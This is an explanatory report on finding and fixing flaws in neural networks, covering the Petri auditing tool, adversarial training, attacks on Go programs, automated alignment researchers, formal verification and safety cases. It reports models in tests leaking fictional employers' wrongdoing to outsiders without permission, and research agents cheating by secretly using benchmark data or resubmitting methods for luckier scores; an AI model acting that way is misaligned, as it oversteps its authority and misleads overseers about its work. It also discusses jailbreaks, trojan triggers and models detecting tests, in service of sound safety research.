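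When people can read a failure, they can test an explanation for it, as researchers did by pasting a traffic light next to a bee. While reading Petri's records, Anthropic's researchers saw models report their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. They suspected four causes and varied each one separately. Models reported more often when working independently instead of assisting a person, when the company's leaders were involved and when there was actual wrongdoing. Dramatic remarks, such as that a regulator "cannot find out about this", had a measurable effect on only two of the models.

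In the most revealing version, the company did nothing wrong. It was discharging clean water into the sea, and its documents said this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it quiet. Models still sometimes reported the company. This suggests that they were responding partly to the story's resemblance to a cover-up, a flaw that people can describe in a sentence and look for in other situations.

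### What the auditor's habits leave out

Petri's auditor doesn't write like most users. Anthropic compared its messages with a large collection of real chats and found that they used the word "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often. They also contained 5.8 times as many questions per message and had a more emotional tone. These differences remained even though the researchers had instructed the auditor to use lower case and imperfect grammar. The differences may make it easier for a target model to detect the test. They also make Petri less likely to find a flaw that appears only with curt commands, or with a user who rambles and never asks a question.

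Early versions of the auditor also asked leading questions. In the experiments on reporting wrongdoing, it asked whether "any authorities" should know, which tested whether the target would respond to a hint rather than whether it would act on its own. Anthropic reduced this by rewriting the instructions, but says the balance between pushing too hard and giving up too early remains imperfect. The auditor also has trouble imitating complicated software, so it is poorly suited to finding failures that depend on how such software responds.

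The judge can introduce its own bias. In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did. Anthropic averaged the results over five auditors and five judges to limit such effects, but averaging can't correct an error that they all make. For example, if every judge scores a certain kind of flattery as politeness, the average won't reveal the flattery.

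Later versions of Petri try to make the tests more like real use. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. A model then compared records of the tests with records of real programming sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the test 4.6% of the time without these materials and 32.8% of the time with them, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When a situation was sufficiently extreme or implausible, the main sign of a test was the task itself, which more realistic prompts, tool descriptions and code can't hide.

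Petri 3.0 goes further with an add-on called Dish. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluations, says Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with the same tools and standing instructions. The auditor then has less to invent. Anthropic has given Meridian Labs control of Petri so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the transfer to May 2026.

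Making a test more realistic doesn't help the auditor decide what to look for. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch and work best with specific instructions from people. Petri scores whether a model encourages a user's delusions, an extreme form of sycophancy, so it might well have caught some of the behaviour that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o. But Anthropic released Petri more than five months after the GPT-4o update, when developers already knew to test for sycophancy.

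## What follows when a flaw is found, and when none is?

OpenAI dealt with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o by going back to the previous one. When no earlier version is free of the flaw, developers can keep the network away from inputs that trigger it, add a check on the network's answers, or retrain it. Retraining might remove the flaw instead of working around it, but developers can easily overestimate how well it has worked.

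### Training on the failures

The usual way to retrain is adversarial training. The developer searches for inputs that make the network fail, gives them the right labels and trains the network on them. For small changes to pictures, the goal is to find the weights that

minimise the average of [max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y)],

where S is again the set of permitted changes and L is the loss. For each batch of pictures, the training program attacks the current network to find a damaging δ for every picture, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It has to repeat the attack each time, because every adjustment can change which δ does the most damage.

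This procedure trains the network to resist only the changes in S. As Casper and colleagues point out, it improves robustness to the attacks used in training but doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds.

In an appendix to their paper on feature-level attacks, researchers tried adversarial training on five pairs of similar classes, such as alligators and crocodiles. For each pair and type of attack, they made 1,024 pictures, half of them with an adversarial feature. They divided the adversarial pictures evenly between the two classes, so the presence of a patch couldn't reveal the answer. After training, the network's accuracy at telling the two classes apart was 42 percentage points higher on average, and 60 points higher for patches. With scuba divers and snorkels, the gain for patches was 69 points, so the network must have been right at most 31% of the time before training, which is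 worse than guessing.

The network evidently learned to handle these features. But choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The researchers don't say in the appendix whether the pictures used to measure the gain were new to the network. They also didn't report attacking the retrained networks again, which might have exposed other features that worked just as well.

### A filter for injuries in stories

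In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) attacked their network again after training it. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and the network, a classifier, was supposed to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers used a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

Contractors first wrote examples by hand that the classifier got wrong, and GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round but kept the number of training examples at 166,210, so a larger training set couldn't explain any improvement.

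| Classifier | Average time to find a failure by hand | Average time with the tool | Injuries missed on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test was too small to show any improvement, even though people had labelled 100,033 story excerpts to find those 2,447 injuries. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Search time was a more sensitive measure, but doubling it doesn't mean the classifier fails half as often in use. An attacker with the tool would still need less than half an hour on average to find a miss.

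The remaining failures seemed less serious. One researcher rated ten failures of each classifier without knowing which classifier had made them, and the final classifier's worst failure only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when members of the research team used the tool with different tactics, they found failures involving direct injuries. The contractors' results therefore depended on their habits as well as on the classifier.

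### A weakness that people could learn to exploit

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, chooses its moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

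In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but gave the adversary no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. They then added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

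A new adversary trained against that version found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it lost the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, already a superhuman level. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary wasn't a strong player in general, and amateurs could beat it.

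One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other leading Go programs. Developers therefore had a very clear description of the flaw, which people could understand, test and teach to others.

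In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

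Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was more of the same training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case KataGo's network design was responsible for the flaw. They then trained adversaries against each defended program. More search generally makes a program harder to beat, so the win rates are comparable only at similar numbers of visits.

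| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
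| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing when it needed to.

The defences did help, as the separately trained adversary rarely won at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had worked very well. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. But in the nine-round experiment, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so running many more rounds would be computationally demanding. An outsider needs only one new attack, and training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended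 program.

The flaw was easy to describe but hard to remove. A person would see all these attacks as versions of one trick, in which the stones inside the ring make little difference to the right reply. The network seems to have learned to handle the kinds of ring in its training games without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues showed that convolutional networks were not the cause, and they suspect that the cause is the way these programs learn by playing against themselves.

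An image classifier retrained on pictures of bees next to traffic lights might classify those pictures correctly but still mistake a bee for a fly when the bee is next to some other set of coloured discs. Pasting in more traffic lights wouldn't reveal this error, so the developer has to repeat the whole search on the retrained network.

### Repairs by automated researchers

Developers have begun to automate repairs to language models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extends the idea to ten failures, including deception, hallucination and leaks of private information.

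Their automated researchers were agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model and shared their results. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one processor and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

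(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

For example, raising a model's score from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, its geometric mean is 43%, while the ordinary average is 63%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

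The researchers also used several checks to see whether a method had done more than raise those scores.

| Check | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | No score clearly below the original model's | The reported methods largely preserved these abilities |
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Better than the original model | Better for all ten failures |
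| Conversations with Petri's auditor | Less of the unwanted behaviour | Less for almost every failure and conversation length |
| The same training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement persists | It persisted |

These checks are stronger than a single test score. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much as KataGo's training on one kind of ring did not protect it from others. But the check on general abilities rejected a method only if the new score's confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, so a method that moderately reduced those abilities could pass. The conversations with Petri's auditor are also a less demanding test than the Go researchers' method of training a new adversary against the repaired model.

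The agents' best methods also did better than experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

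The researchers detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others secretly used benchmark data. Any cheating the monitors missed would still be in the results.

The method also depends on good benchmarks for the failure. OpenAI had no such benchmark for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. Automation may greatly reduce the work of repairing a flaw, but only after people have found, described and measured it.

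### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may mean that the network has none of the kind sought, or that the search was too weak. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a probability p that the network has a serious flaw, and the search would find such a flaw with probability s. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If the probability p that a network has a flaw is 50% before a search, and the search would find nine flaws in ten, finding nothing lowers p to about 9%. The best single tool in the trojan survey helped people recognise only 47% of the triggers. If a search with that success rate found nothing, p would fall only to about 35%. That figure is probably optimistic for natural flaws, because the survey gave people and tools help that a developer wouldn't have.

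A serious flaw can go unnoticed for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weaknesses before their attack in 2022. Millions of ordinary games would have provided little evidence about how KataGo plays in positions that good players never create.

A standard set of attacks also becomes less informative as researchers invent new attacks and developers design defences with the old ones in mind. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several examples. Re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack lowered their measured robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In another comparison, researchers tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' accuracy under the worst attack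 was below random guessing, even when their average results had improved.

Automated tools that search for flaws can also be weaker than they look. One AI agent in Talluri's review succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises in breaking defences but only 13% of tasks with real defence code. A developer who saw only the first figure would put far too much trust in the agent's failure to break a real system.

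Developers can make a failed search more informative by estimating s. They can plant flaws that the searchers don't know about, record how much time and computation the search used, and let the searchers adapt to the defence. These steps do not give a reliable value of s for a kind of flaw that nobody has imagined.

### Proofs for a stated set of inputs

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than a search that finds no failures, because it can prove that a stated set of inputs contains none. Huang and colleagues describe verifiers that instead calculate limits on what the network can do when an exact answer would take too long.

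Suppose part of a network receives an input x between 0 and 1 and computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x + 1). The network gives the right answer whenever b − a is above 0.4. Since b − a is always 1, the network never fails. But a quick verifier that considers a and b separately finds only that a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 2. Those bounds allow b − a to be as low as 0, so the verifier can't prove that the network is safe.

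The verifier can then split the problem. If x is at most 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and b is at least 1. If x is at least 0.5, then a is at most 1 and b is at least 1.5. In both cases b − a is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. But the number of cases grows quickly. Splitting each of 20 inputs once gives more than a million cases, and an ordinary ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting, but the general problem is NP-hard.

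When Huang and colleagues wrote their survey, verifiers could handle only small networks or gave only approximate bounds. They have since improved, and the 2022 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 138 million weights. But proofs for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to particular pictures. They can't show that a network recognises cows on beaches, because nobody can define the set of all such pictures as conditions on pixel values. For the same reason, no verifier can yet prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

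Proofs are most useful when the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. A proof could therefore cover ranges of realistic situations.

Randomised smoothing makes some guarantees possible for much larger networks. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If a share q of all noisy copies gets that answer, and q is more than half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

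σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and q = 99%, the limit is about 0.58. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, this is about two-fifths of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1.73, so even a tiny sticker falls outside the guarantee. The system also has to estimate q from a finite number of copies, which makes the guarantee statistical.

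Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed them in three established verifiers. Even a valid proof establishes only the property that someone specified, which may not be the one that matters for safety.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers who can't prove that failures are impossible may still be able to show that failures are very rare. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling needs about three million trials without a failure to put the failure rate below one in a million. For very reliable classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues suggest a more efficient method, multi-level splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) developed in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

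Suppose a network fails when a wrong class scores higher than the right one, and this happens for one input in a million. A program draws 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 closest to failing. These set a threshold that about one random input in ten reaches. The program copies the 100 inputs and changes the copies in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a copy below the threshold, until it has 1,000 varied inputs that reach it. It then keeps the 100 of these closest to failing and repeats the process.

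If the most dangerous tenth of the sixth set consists of failures, the estimated failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

If each new example takes 20 random steps, the calculation needs about 100,000 runs of the network. Under ideal conditions, the estimate would typically be wrong by about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

The main assumption is that the score starts to change as inputs approach a failure, so that small random steps can lead there. This may not hold for a trojan. If a yellow square changes the answer completely but half a square does nothing, the score can't guide the program towards the square. The program could then miss the trojan and report a tiny failure rate. The estimate also applies only to the distribution of inputs that the developer chose.

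Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the same problem for small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates to values too rare to observe. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

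Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen when many more people used a model than had tested it (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they estimated each question's chance of producing a harmful answer, however small. They then used the riskiest questions in a small test to estimate how risky the worst questions would be in a much larger set.

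In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 1,000 questions produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 questions does so once in 10,000 attempts. If the risk keeps rising tenfold each time the number of questions does, the riskiest of a million questions will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they tested. The forecasts depend on the trend continuing and on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers. A new jailbreak that spreads online could break both assumptions.

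### The decision to deploy

Aircraft and car manufacturers must show a certification authority that a product meets safety requirements before they release it. Developers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The argument starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong, such as "this X-ray reader will cause fewer than one harmful error per 10,000 scans in these hospitals". The developer must then explain what could make the claim false and give evidence against each possibility.

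Suppose the ordinary test shows that the reader makes a dangerous error on 0.5% of familiar scans, and that radiologists catch 99% of those errors. That leaves about 0.5 harmful errors per 10,000 scans. Suppose also that 0.5% of all scans come from unfamiliar equipment. The developer cautiously assumes that the reader gets all of these dangerously wrong and that radiologists catch only 90% of the errors. That adds 5 harmful errors per 10,000 scans, so the total is about 5.5 and the claim fails.

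Halving the error rate on familiar scans would lower the total only to about 5.25. The developer would gain much more by blocking scans from unfamiliar equipment or collecting test images from it. A search for failures could show whether any familiar scans belong with the risky group, for instance because the reader relies on the marker in the corner. A proof that small changes in brightness can't alter the answer would rule out one narrow cause of error, but it wouldn't reduce errors on scans from unfamiliar equipment.

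The 99% may be the weakest number in this example. It depends on radiologists catching the reader's dangerous errors at a known rate, but they may find the same scans difficult or come to trust the reader too much. Treating safeguards as independent when they tend to fail together can make a safety case look much stronger than it is. Uber made this kind of mistake when it relied on an inattentive safety driver.

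Monitoring after release can test these assumptions if someone finds out which answers were wrong. At 5.5 harmful errors per 10,000 scans, a hospital group with 100,000 scans a year would see about one a week, but it would see a one-in-a-million failure only about once in ten years. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun, so the developer needs a way to stop the system quickly. If the developer retrains the network to fix a problem, the earlier test results and proofs apply to the old weights, and at least some of that work has to be repeated.

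Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require some of this evidence for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the threats that security measures must address where appropriate.

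Article 15 doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, a maximum failure rate, or how long a provider must search for adversarial examples. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of this detail. Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and others that compares the article's wording with machine learning terminology and identifies legal problems in developing those standards.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
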